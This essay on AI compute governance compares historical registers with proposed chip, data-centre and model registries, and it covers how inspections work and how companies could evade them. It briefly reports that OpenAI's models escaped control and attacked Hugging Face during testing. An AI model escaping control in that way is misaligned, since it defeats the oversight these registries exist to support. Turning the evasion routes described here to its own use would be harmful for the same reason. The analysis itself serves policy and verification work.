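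Baptism records might miss people who avoided the church altogether, so the researchers also used a 1782 house-to-house list of the inhabitants of Cardington, Bedfordshire. They traced all but ten of 237 marriages. About a quarter of the people listed would have married before the Act, and the missing marriages were spread fairly evenly across the two periods. This is good evidence that villagers complied, but it doesn't show that the penalty made them comply. Even before the Act, at least 80% of the Kilsby couples had married in an Anglican church, though not always the correct one. Probert and D'Arcy Brown conclude that the Act succeeded largely because, outside London, it required people to do roughly what they already did.

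The Act did not apply to the royal family, to Quakers or Jews marrying among themselves, or to marriages overseas or in Scotland. The exemption spared Quakers and Jews an Anglican ceremony but left their marriages without a clear legal basis. As late as 1847, Parliament had to pass a law "to remove Doubts" about these marriages (*Marriages Act, 1847*, Irish Statute Book).

Scotland was the larger gap, because consent alone still made a marriage there and English courts recognised it. Couples who could not get their parents' permission travelled north, and marrying them became a business in Gretna Green, just over the border. The journey took days, so probably far fewer couples married this way than had married at the Fleet. Parliament left this route open for a century, until 1856, when it required one of the couple to have lived in Scotland for 21 days before the wedding.

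### Treaties

Before the First World War, governments regularly made agreements that their own parliaments did not know about. Other countries had to guess who would fight beside whom. Donaldson (2017) reports in *The Survival of the Secret Treaty* that a British Foreign Office memorandum of 1878 listed only about ten secret alliances that Britain had made since 1800, but that there were also secret treaties of other kinds. In 1917, Russia's new Bolshevik government published the Tsar's wartime agreements, in which the Allies had divided up territory they had not yet won. In January 1918, President Woodrow Wilson made open treaties the first of his Fourteen Points for peace.

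The result was Article 18 of the Covenant, the founding treaty of the League of Nations. It required members to register every new treaty with the League's secretariat, which would publish it. Wilson contributed the penalty that no treaty would be binding until registered. The aim was partly to remove causes of distrust between states, according to the United Nations' *Review of the regulations to give effect to Article 102* (2017).

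France and Belgium tested the rule in its first year. They signed a military accord in September 1920 and exchanged letters approving it, then registered the letters but kept the accord secret. Anyone could look up that an agreement existed and when it was approved, but not what either country had promised. Eric Drummond, the head of the secretariat, decided that he had to rely on "the pledged word" of the two governments that nothing in the accord conflicted with the Covenant.

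Governments found other ways around Article 18. Only military delegates signed the Franco-Polish accord of 1921, which made it look like a technical arrangement between armies. The French government admitted in a 1922 note that the accord contained political terms, including the circumstances in which the two countries had to help each other. Because it was unregistered, the accord was not legally binding, but Donaldson finds the French calling for its "strict" execution and the Poles insisting on the military credits it had promised them.

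Britain's Treasury resisted registering financial arrangements, some of which the government had not shown to its own Parliament. A Foreign Office official admitted in 1927 that there must be "a considerable number" of agreements his department had not registered, including some it had never seen. Much of this failure to register was probably due to carelessness or doubt about what counted as a treaty. Secrecy also made it hard to tell true reports from false ones. When a German newspaper printed a forged Franco-Czech military treaty, the French and Czech governments were delighted because they could truthfully deny it.

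Courts seldom applied the penalty. Hudson (1934), in *Legal Effect of Unregistered Treaties in Practice*, found that the Permanent Court of International Justice had never refused to apply a treaty because it was unregistered. In a dispute between Greece and Britain, the court relied on an agreement that was registered six days after the judgment. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each of the unregistered treaties that the court applied involved at least one country outside the League.

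Hudson found only two disputes in which anyone had argued about the penalty, and both show how it could help a party escape its obligations. In 1928, Mexico told a commission on French claims that the treaty creating the commission was not binding, because France had not shown that the treaty was registered. Mexico had already cooperated with the commission for three years. The commission's president rejected the argument because Mexico was not a League member, but he accepted that an unregistered treaty between two members would not be binding.

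The other dispute was over a 1923 treaty in which El Salvador and its neighbours promised not to recognise governments that came to power by coup. General Martínez seized power in El Salvador in late 1931, and the neighbours were slow to recognise him. In August 1933, El Salvador's National Assembly unanimously declared that the treaty did not exist because it was unregistered. But El Salvador could have registered it at any time in the previous ten years, since the League let one party register a treaty alone. It had also already given formal notice that it would leave the treaty in 1934, which made sense only if the treaty existed.

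The main difficulty with voiding unregistered agreements between states is that the penalty can fall on the country that kept its word. Suppose two countries sign a treaty and neither registers it. If one carries out its side, the other can refuse to do the same by citing its own failure to register.

A committee of legal experts had already seen the problem in 1921. They argued that a treaty exists once the parties have consented to it, and that registration is a formality whose absence only suspends the duty to carry the treaty out. They proposed that states should instead lose the right to invoke an unregistered treaty before the League's bodies. The Manchester Guardian called the proposal "a threat to the League", and the League's Assembly postponed a decision until the matter lapsed.

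The UN Charter, adopted in 1945, used wording very close to the committee's. Article 102 still requires members to register their treaties, but the only penalty is that a party to an unregistered treaty may not invoke it before a UN organ, such as the International Court of Justice. The drafters had 25 years of evidence that governments ignored the older penalty and courts avoided it. Hudson, who had collected much of that evidence, attended the drafting subcommittee as an informal observer. The change also made the rule consistent again with the general principle that states must keep their agreements. In 1994, in a case between Qatar and Bahrain, the Court confirmed that registering a treaty late, or not at all, does not affect its validity.

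Read literally, the softer penalty in Article 102 stops a party to an unregistered treaty from relying on it at the International Court of Justice, but doesn't stop a country that never signed it. The party can still take the treaty to an arbitration tribunal outside the UN, or retaliate against a breach without going to any court. *Introduction to the Symposium on Megan Donaldson* (Deeks, 2018) includes such retaliation among the reasons secret treaties remain workable.

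By 2017, states had registered more than 70,000 treaties with the UN and were adding over 1,400 a year. The UN concedes that "a significant number" of treaties in force are missing, but it cannot say how many because no complete list exists. It attributes some of the gaps to governments that don't know they must register treaties or lack the staff to do so. One legal scholar cited by Donaldson suspects that the weaker penalty also made states less careful, which is possible, although they were careless under Article 18 too. The missing agreements are not necessarily improper. Deeks finds that most of the modern secret agreements that have come to light are consistent with their signatories' other legal obligations, and partly credits government lawyers for this.

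### Whaling

Commercial whaling had catch limits and a central record of catches, but the record was false for decades. In 1946 the main whaling countries signed a convention that created the International Whaling Commission, which set quotas, minimum sizes and a list of protected species. Each factory ship, which processed whales at sea, carried inspectors, but the ship's own government appointed them, reported the catch and punished any offences. The commission could not impose penalties itself.

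The Soviet Union kept accurate whaling figures for its own use and sent false ones abroad. It reported killing about 2,700 humpback whales in the southern hemisphere after the war, but killed more than 48,000, about 25,000 of them in two seasons from 1959 to 1961. The Soviet inspectors on board knew the reports were false, as did the scientists. Some of the scientists secretly kept the real records, including Dmitry Tormosov, who hid his in a potato cellar. Alexey Yablokov, a biologist who advised President Yeltsin, made the fraud public in 1993. Using surviving Soviet reports, the biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham have since estimated that nearly 180,000 whales went unreported worldwide between 1948 and 1979, about a third of all those the Soviet fleets killed.

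Other countries suspected unreported catches because humpbacks disappeared from the coasts of Australia and New Zealand much faster than the reported catches could explain, but this did not prove who had killed them. The whaling countries agreed in 1963 to place foreign observers on one another's ships, at a time when the Soviet Union was also refusing the inspections that the United States wanted for a nuclear test ban. They did not start doing so until 1972.

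Large-scale Soviet falsification then mostly stopped. The observers were probably a large part of the reason, given the timing and the difficulty of hiding a forty-tonne humpback from a foreigner on deck. But by 1972 the fleets had already killed most of the whales whose capture they would have hidden. Some misreporting of sperm whales also appears to have continued, in details such as size and sex, which are easier to falsify than the number of carcasses.

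The choice of observers was another weakness. The Soviet Union and Japan exchanged them with each other, and both countries wanted whaling to continue. Japan's own catch reports also gave it a reason to be lenient. In the late 1960s, its North Pacific fleets reported that about 97% of the female sperm whales they caught met the minimum length. According to the Soviets' internal records, which they had no reason to falsify, only about 7% of the females their own fleets caught in those waters were that long. A Japanese observer would probably notice thousands of illegal humpbacks but might overlook many undersized sperm whales.

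The scheme also did not cover ships outside the convention. In the 1970s the *Sierra*, a whaling ship that sailed under a series of flags of convenience, hunted in the Atlantic without quotas or observers and sold the meat to Japan. It stopped whaling only after the conservationist Paul Watson rammed it in 1979.

### Credit derivatives

In a credit default swap, the most common credit derivative, one party pays a regular fee and the other promises to compensate it if a named borrower defaults. Traders at banks and hedge funds agreed these swaps by telephone or electronic message and confirmed them in writing afterwards, often by fax. By 2005, they were making trades faster than they confirmed them, and the 14 largest dealers had about 150,000 unconfirmed trades, well over half of them more than 30 days old.

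Transfers made matters worse. Suppose a bank buys protection from a hedge fund on $10 million of a borrower's debt, and the fund later passes its side of the contract to another dealer to get out of it. The standard contract required the bank's prior consent, but funds often didn't ask for it. The bank might learn about the transfer only when a payment arrived from a firm it didn't expect. If the borrower had defaulted before then, the bank would have claimed $10 million from a fund that no longer considered itself responsible, and the new dealer might have recorded different terms.

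No single dealer could easily fix this. A bank that refused transfers without consent would have annoyed its hedge fund customers, who could take their business to a competitor that allowed them. AI companies face the same difficulty over pausing, except that the dealers had regulators who could bring them together. In September 2005, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called in the 14 dealers, along with their other regulators from the United States and abroad. The dealers promised in writing to reduce the number of confirmations outstanding for more than 30 days by 30% within four months. They also adopted a common procedure that required all parties to consent to a transfer, and regularly reported their backlogs to the regulators.

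A year later, the number of confirmations more than 30 days old had fallen by 85%, and dealers were confirming more than 80% of trades electronically. No new law required this. The dealers had committed to numerical targets with a deadline and a baseline, and they reported their progress to supervisors who could put pressure on any bank that fell behind. OpenAI's 20% pledge had no such supervisor. The dealers also benefited directly, because each wanted to know who owed it money. A register meant only to reassure outsiders would not offer its participants that kind of benefit.

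In late 2006 the industry's clearing company, the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, opened a central electronic record of credit default swaps. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, rumours put the swaps on its debt at $400 billion, but the record showed $72 billion. Once dealers had offset what they owed one another, about $5 billion changed hands. The record was voluntary, however, and suited standard contracts. It did not include most of the customised swaps that ruined the insurer AIG, and regulators did not see how much risk was concentrated in one company.

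G20 leaders agreed in 2009 that firms should report all such contracts to central databases called trade repositories. Reporting became mandatory in the European Union in February 2014, and both parties to a trade had to report it. A regulator could in principle compare the two reports to find mistakes, but in the early years many reports could not be paired, often because the parties had not agreed on a shared identification number for the trade. Other reports were paired but disagreed on the terms. If only one party had been required to report, the data would have contained the same mistakes without the mismatches that helped reveal them.

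European lawmakers backed the duty with fines. The regulation states that breaking its reporting rules does not affect a contract's validity, so a bank can't escape a losing trade by failing to report it, as El Salvador tried to do with its treaty. But fines can be small relative to the number of offences. In 2017 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Merrill Lynch £34.5 million for leaving 68.5 million derivatives transactions unreported, about 50 pence each.

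### How AI compute compares

| Case | Who witnessed | What made people register | What escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Priest or minister, and other witnesses | A marriage outside the rules was void | Weddings in Scotland and overseas; false addresses |
| Treaties | Nobody independent; the parties submit the text | Before 1945, unregistered treaties were void on paper; now parties cannot invoke them before UN organs | Secret annexes; agreements that nobody submits |
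| Whaling | Inspectors from the ship's own country; foreign observers from 1972 | Little, since each government policed its own fleet | Most of the Soviet fraud; ships outside the convention |
| Credit derivatives | The other party to the trade | Supervisors' pressure, then fines | Customised swaps before 2008; reports that did not match |

Voiding unregistered agreements has a great advantage over fines because nobody has to catch the offender. A person who never registered a contract reveals this when asking a court to enforce it. Suppose a company has a contract worth $10 million and sees a 5% chance of needing a court to enforce it. If the law voids unregistered contracts, not registering has an expected cost of $500,000. With a $1 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost is $100,000, and it falls to zero if the regulator stops looking.

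The threat of denying legal force to unregistered agreements loses its advantage when the parties never expect to need a court. It worked for marriage because a wife or an heir might need one. France and Poland did not intend to sue each other over a secret military accord, so losing legal force mattered little to them. An AI developer is in much the same position, because a model's finished weights work equally well whether or not its training run has legal recognition.

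Lawmakers could get part of the effect by tying registration to something the developer needs from others, for instance by making it illegal to sell access to an unregistered model. The developer would then have to show the registration to earn money from the model. But this would not affect a company that used the model only internally. In that case, a government would have to rely on fines or criminal penalties, which would require it to detect the unregistered model.

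Credit derivatives are the most encouraging comparison when developers rent their chips. A cloud provider and its customer both know how many GPU-hours changed hands, and each has a financial reason to keep an accurate record, just as two dealers do. If both reported to a regulator, it could compare the figures. As in 2005, there are also only a few large companies involved, and their governments can summon them to a meeting. The comparison fails for a company such as Google, which trains its models in its own data centres, so there is no counterparty whose records could contradict its own. It is also weaker where the provider has invested in its customer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI. The two still disagree about the bill, but they might both prefer to keep it from outsiders, as France and Belgium did with their accord. Invoices also show only how much compute the customer used, not what it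 was used for.

Whaling is a closer comparison for companies that own their chips. The operator reports its own use of a limited resource, competitors cannot see inside, and the operator's government may share its interest in concealment. Foreign observers helped in whaling because whale carcasses were huge and lay on an open deck. Machines in a data centre look the same whether they are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one, so a human observer would need instruments or access to the machines' records. However, data centres do not move and they need large electricity connections, so an unlisted one would be harder to hide than a whaling ship in the Southern Ocean.

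The Soviet whaling fraud stayed hidden for 45 years, and the evidence of it came from insiders. On the illustrative figures used earlier, cheating under a 12-week pause agreement would benefit the cheater if it stayed hidden for more than eight weeks.

Parties to AI commitments, like parties to treaties, can easily narrow what they disclose. A company could register a training run by name and date but leave its size and purpose in an unregistered document, much as France and Belgium did when they registered their letters. It could also describe the run as several experiments, each below the size that requires registration. The League's officials could not demand the missing text, but a national regulator could, at least from companies in its own country.

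A developer can avoid its own country's rules by renting a cluster abroad, as English couples did by marrying at Gretna Green, but it doesn't have to travel. In the search for marriages in Kilsby, the parish's own register accounted for 44 of 100 couples, and the researchers needed combined indexes of many parishes to find most of the others. A regulator with records from one country's data centres could miss a similar share of a company's compute. Its task would also be harder, because the historians could stop looking for a wedding once they had found it, while a regulator checking a compute ceiling would have to search everywhere the company might have rented chips.

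## Registers of chips and data centres

A hardware register is a list of AI chips that records each chip's owner and location. It would show how many chips a company has in total, which chip logs and cloud invoices cannot show.

Shavit included supply-chain monitoring in his 2023 design for verifying training limits. Inspectors would examine a random sample of a company's chips for traces of a forbidden run, and governments would track chip sales so that the company couldn't buy chips and leave them out of its total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make AI chips, hidden data centres may be hard to detect, and several sites may be able to train one model together. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes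 that an international chip agreement start with unique identification numbers and a registry, and then add a chain of custody.

### From the factory to the rack

These proposals leave many details open, but a working register would need roughly five steps:

1. The maker gives each chip a serial number and enters it in the register when the chip passes its final factory test.
2. Whenever the chip changes hands, the seller and the buyer both report the sale, and the registrar updates the owner and location.
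3. Every data centre above a set level of electric power registers its operator, its capacity and the serial numbers of its chips.
4. Inspectors pick entries at random and compare them with the chips in the racks.
5. When a chip wears out, an inspector watches its destruction and closes the entry.

If a company could remove chips from the register without proving they had been scrapped, it could report 5,000 working chips as scrap and move them somewhere else. Inspectors could not check those entries, because the chips would supposedly no longer exist.

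Electric power is a convenient threshold for data centres because outsiders can measure it. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, at 946 megawatts (MW) and the equivalent of 1.112 million H100s, or nearly 1,200 per megawatt. H100s themselves are less efficient than the newest chips, so 1,000 per megawatt is a reasonable round number. A 1 MW threshold would therefore exempt sites with up to about 1,000 chips. One such site would need 289 days to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but ten working together would match the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that a state evading a treaty might spread a run over several sites, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small ones. A chip register would help by showing that one owner had chips at ten small addresses.

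### Plan A

The fullest version of a register is in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* calls its recommended course "Plan A". *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, from the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, lists the hardware rules. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need government permission to resell chips. Data centres would have to be very secure against cyber-attack, and those that train models would enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database. Eventually the chips would carry software that let either government stop them.

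According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would first order the few factories that make AI chips to sell new ones only to licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Then they would move nearly all the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other country's auditors could inspect. This goes further than an ordinary register, because once every legal chip is in a whitesite, any AI chip found elsewhere is a violation, whoever owns it.

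Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter, says the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. He is a sympathetic source, having contributed some of Plan A's text and recommended grants for the technology. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment describes core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. He also objects to calling the deal "trustless", because each country would still have to trust the inspectors, their equipment and the other country's first declaration of what it owns.

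The register depends less on new technology than the rest of Plan A does. According to *Mechanisms to Verify*, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into the buildings. Friedman's point about the first declaration is harder to answer, because inspectors can only compare the racks with a list that someone else drew up.

### What random inspection can find

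Suppose that a fraction *f* of the register's entries are false, meaning that the chip isn't where its entry places it. An inspector who picks one entry at random has a probability of 1 − *f* of picking a true one. If the register is large and the inspector picks *n* entries, the probability that they are all true is (1 − *f*)^*n*. So the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

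If 1% of a register's entries are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. More generally, a 95% chance takes about 3/*f* checks, where *f* is the fraction of entries that are false. The size of the register hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million chips as for 100,000.

But in a fleet the size of OpenAI's, one per cent would be 17,000 of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. An inspector would need about 510 checks to have a 95% chance of noticing that 10,000 were missing, though the checks would still be cheap compared with the value of the chips.

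The formula assumes that the inspector chooses each chip from the whole register. This could mean travelling to hundreds of buildings, so an inspectorate might prefer to visit three buildings and check 100 chips in each. Suppose the company registers the same number of chips at each of 100 buildings, and one building is empty. One per cent of entries are false, as before, and the inspector still makes 300 checks, but the chance of visiting the empty building is only 3%.

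The company must also have no time to move chips ahead of the inspector. One way to ensure this is to monitor the sites between visits. The draft treaty text in If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII* provides for continuous verification at declared clusters, with options including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

Honest mistakes also make cheating harder to detect, because technicians replace failed chips and sometimes forget to record it. If such mistakes normally affect 1% of entries, a single mismatch proves very little, and a company could hide another 1% of its chips among them. The inspector then has to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 1%. Doing so with a 5% risk of a wrong conclusion in each direction takes about 1,550 checks, instead of the 300 needed if there were no honest mistakes.

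Sampling a register's entries cannot reveal a chip that nobody entered. Suppose a company accurately registers 100,000 chips and keeps 20,000 more in an unlisted building. Even checking all 100,000 entries would not reveal the other 20,000. Inspectors can also pick chips from racks and look up their serial numbers in the register. This would catch unregistered chips in the buildings they visit, but not in buildings they don't know about.

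A strong reason to register chips at the factory, before anyone has a motive to hide them, is that a chip that later disappears leaves a false entry in the register. If an importer has 100,000 registered chips and has secretly passed on 20,000, one entry in five is false, and 14 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Investigators may have already found a gap of this kind at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the company has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia.

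### Finding chips that nobody registered

Inspectors can compare the register with factory output, because the number of chips made should equal the number registered plus the number destroyed. Chips are made on silicon wafers, and some on each wafer are defective. If a factory processes 100,000 wafers with room for 60 chips on each, and declares that 80% of the chips work, it should register 4.8 million. If 81% actually work, the factory has 60,000 unregistered chips, enough for six of the example clusters, and its wafer records would look normal. Inspectors would therefore need to attend final testing, where they could count working chips directly. Suppliers of the specialised memory that AI chips need could provide a second count.

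Sales and customs records show where chips went next. To collect a 25% tariff, the United States requires Nvidia's H200 chips to pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The laboratory would be a convenient place to record serial numbers. But the institute doubts that the United States can verify much after delivery, because buyers can redirect chips inside China and shell companies can hide who is using them.

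Power use is a rougher guide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates it as usable now for coarse detection, along with infrared images that show a building's waste heat. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise a false alarm. Large clusters are much easier to find this way than small ones. Training BLOOM, an open language model, drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts. A 10,000-chip cluster would need around 10 megawatts, but its owner could try to disguise this as a factory's consumption. In one branch of the Plan A scenario, China hides a project under a hydroelectric dam, where the power would never have to cross the public grid.

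Satellites can show large buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its researchers find data centres through news reports and satellite images, study permits and company disclosures, and estimate computing capacity. This works well for the largest data centres. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled more than 500 systems from public sources, estimates that it captured only 10–20% of existing systems. The dataset excluded systems below 1% of the leading system's performance at the time. With Colossus 2 as the leader, that cut-off would be about 11,000 H100-equivalents, so a public search could miss many clusters large enough to cross the EU's threshold within a month.

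Governments have better satellites than research institutes and can intercept communications. Insiders may be just as useful, as they were in Soviet whaling, and *Mechanisms to Verify* says whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective.

### Old chips and smuggled chips

If a register began today, millions of chips would already be in use. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his system needed, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. Because of these chips and consumer hardware, a verifier can be sure of detecting only training runs above a certain size. He expected this to matter less as the old chips became obsolete.

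According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is still a lot of compute relative to the legal thresholds. The hidden project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, 50 times as many as the example cluster. At 40% utilisation, these chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than 15 times California's threshold.

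Plan A can tolerate this because it aims to keep a cheater from overtaking everyone else. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, 400 times as many as the hidden project has. According to the scenario's calculations, the cheater would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, assuming it learns little from better training methods developed elsewhere. An agreement with a fixed ceiling, such as the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), could be broken many times over with the same hidden chips.

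Smuggling would make the starting count of chips uncertain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate extrapolates from known cases. In one large case, according to Epoch AI, American prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China. At $40,000 per H100, the price Astral Codex Ten gives, that would be about 60,000 chips.

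### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip could also help confirm its own entry. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond and have to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km between the server and the chip.

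Suppose the register places a chip in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply from the chip in 3 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 300 km away if the signal travels by fibre, or 450 km if it travels by radio, which is faster. Shanghai is about 3,800 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds by fibre or 25 by radio. An owner can add delay to make a chip seem further away but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is weaker evidence that it is far away, because a busy network could also have caused the delay.

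The method can usually identify a region, and often a country, but not a building, because cables rarely follow straight lines and the chip takes time to sign its answer. Near a border, it can also fail to identify the country. DayOne Nusajaya, one of the largest data centres on Epoch AI's list, is in Malaysia, just across a narrow strait from Singapore, and a server in Singapore could not reliably be used to determine which side a chip was on. The imprecision has some value for companies, which can prove that a chip is in a permitted country without revealing the exact site.

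*Mechanisms to Verify* identifies theft of the private key as the main security weakness. If an owner extracts the key from a chip in Shanghai, a computer in Singapore can use it to impersonate the chip. A chip can also be switched off, and a registrar cannot tell remotely whether it has failed or been smuggled. Still, remote checks take so few resources that a registrar could query every capable chip each day and send inspectors to look for those that stop responding.

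### The Chip Security Act

Members of both houses of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would direct the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in 2026 with overwhelming support, and senators added a companion version to their annual defence bill through a manager's amendment (a package of agreed changes), according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, but neither step made it law.

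The same amendment included versions of two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would write export controls on advanced chips into statute, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment. Neither these bills nor the Chip Security Act would create a general register. The Chip Security Act is about exports, so it would not count the chips in Memphis or Indiana, where American companies have some of their largest clusters.

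Chip makers have begun to offer tracking voluntarily. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that data-centre operators can install to monitor their own chips, including their location. It could help an honest cloud provider find stolen hardware, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

Export law already gives operators a reason to keep records. Mondaq's briefing warns that even a foreign company that only houses its tenants' servers may be liable if those servers contain restricted chips. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. The briefing advises operators to know which chips they host, who owns them and what they are for. A registrar could ask for the same records.

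Other countries may resist a register that only the US government can read. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai discuss a US rule under which a project buying more than 1,000 chips would probably need US approval before anyone could apply for an export licence for it. They object that the applicant would have to disclose sensitive commercial information, such as the data centre's purpose, and that the disclosure would be largely one-way. Plan A would avoid the complaint about one-way disclosure by giving both countries the same access.

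### Rented chips and other kinds of chip

A register gives a chip's owner and location, which may reveal little about who uses it. Introl, a data-centre contractor, reports in *Data Centers as Grid Stabilizers* that Chinese firms gained access to more than 2,300 banned Nvidia Blackwell chips by renting them offshore. It also reports that the US House voted 369–22 to extend export controls to cloud computing. Introl's summary is brief and the company sells services to the industry, but the loophole is real, because a register could accurately list every one of those chips under a legal owner at a legal address.

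To close this gap, cloud providers would have to identify their large customers and those customers' ultimate owners. Ansari rates such checks as feasible in the near term and notes that the billing records already exist. But a customer can divide its business among providers. A company that wants 10,000 chips could rent 2,000 from each of five providers, and none of them would see a large cluster. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's accumulated chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. In this example, someone would also have to add up the five providers' counts.

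When a company keeps the chips it designs, there may be no sale to report, so the factory that manufactures them would have to make the first entry in the register. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and installs many of them in its own data centres. Registering the chips that Huawei designs and has made in China would require the Chinese government's cooperation. Without it, foreign intelligence agencies would have to estimate the number.

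Every register also needs a definition of an AI chip, and companies will design products that fall just below it, as Nvidia did for the Chinese market when the United States limited chip performance. Plan A leaves out ordinary phones and computers because training one frontier model would take an estimated 5–10% of all those in the world. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips in separate places rather than consumer devices. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to double, the plan would limit production with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

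## Legal duties to register training runs, models and deployments

A chip register shows who owns the hardware, but a government depends mostly on a company's own filings to learn what the company trained on it and how it uses the resulting model. Several governments require such filings or have tried to. Their rules specify in detail when a company must file, but few provide for anyone to check the contents.

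### The proposal for a national registry

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. It proposed requiring anyone developing a model with abilities near or slightly above GPT-4's to register it with a secure government office, perhaps in the Commerce Department. Developers would confidentially describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the weights or the data themselves. The model would not have to meet any safety standard.

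The proposal would also make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Customers would then ask for proof of registration, so enforcement would not depend on inspectors, as with the 1753 Marriage Act.

The proposed penalty for a false filing is less convincing. Hadfield and her co-authors suggest striking the model from the register "at a minimum", but a hospital whose records system relied on the model would then have to stop using the model or break the law. A regulator might well hesitate to put thousands of innocent customers in that position, so a developer with enough customers could file falsely and count on that hesitation.

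McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked the idea out in detail, with Hadfield as a co-author. They rely on the ban for most of the enforcement but add fines set as a percentage of the developer's annual turnover, which a regulator can impose without cutting anyone off. A developer would have to register a model that met any of four conditions:

- training used at least 10^26 FLOP
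- the training data came to at least 10^14 tokens (words or pieces of words)
- at least 10^12 of its parameters are active when it runs
- training used at least 10^23 FLOP, and the model specialises in a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or hacking, or has proved helpful in one

The entry would include the compute used in training and any retraining, the origin of the data, the security around the weights, and the results of any tests the developer had run. The developer would confirm or correct it twice a year. Most of the entry would stay confidential, but anyone could look up whether a model was registered.

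A customer who finds no registry entry for a model can't tell whether the model is illegal or too small to need one, because that depends on the training compute, which the customer can't see. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to give their large customers a contractual guarantee. A customer could sue over a false guarantee, but somebody would first have to discover that it was false.

They would also let developers wait until just before public release to register. They argue that earlier filings would be less reliable, since a developer can't report test results or final compute for an unfinished model, and that many models are never released. They admit that other industries register sooner. American manufacturers must register a pesticide before they make it and a drug before they test it on people. They also admit that a model could do harm before release, for instance by escaping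 control during a test. OpenAI's models did roughly that in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, so the case for waiting looks weaker now than in 2024.

### The American reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 briefly required companies in the United States to report their training of AI models (Federal Register, 2023). The order told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of the most powerful models about their current and planned training, how they protected the training process and the weights, who held the weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Until the department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data was mainly biological.

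Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal networking. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, that is about 100,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40% utilisation.

Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), which would have worked as follows:

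1. Every quarter, a company emails the department's Bureau of Industry and Security about any training run above 10^26 operations, any cluster above the threshold, and any of either that it plans in the next six months.
2. The bureau sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If the notification or the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to complete them. It has seven days to answer requests for clarification.
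4. A company that no longer has anything to report confirms this for seven quarters, after which it can stop.

The six-month forecast matters because a training run can start and finish between quarterly notifications. If a company files on 15 April, decides a few days later to train a model on 100,000 chips, and begins on 20 April, training ends around 19 May. The next notification is due on 15 July, eight weeks after the run ends, and the detailed answers arrive later. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that the department hadn't justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. Annual reports would have saved little time, since the department estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies. They also could have reached officials many months after the model was finished.

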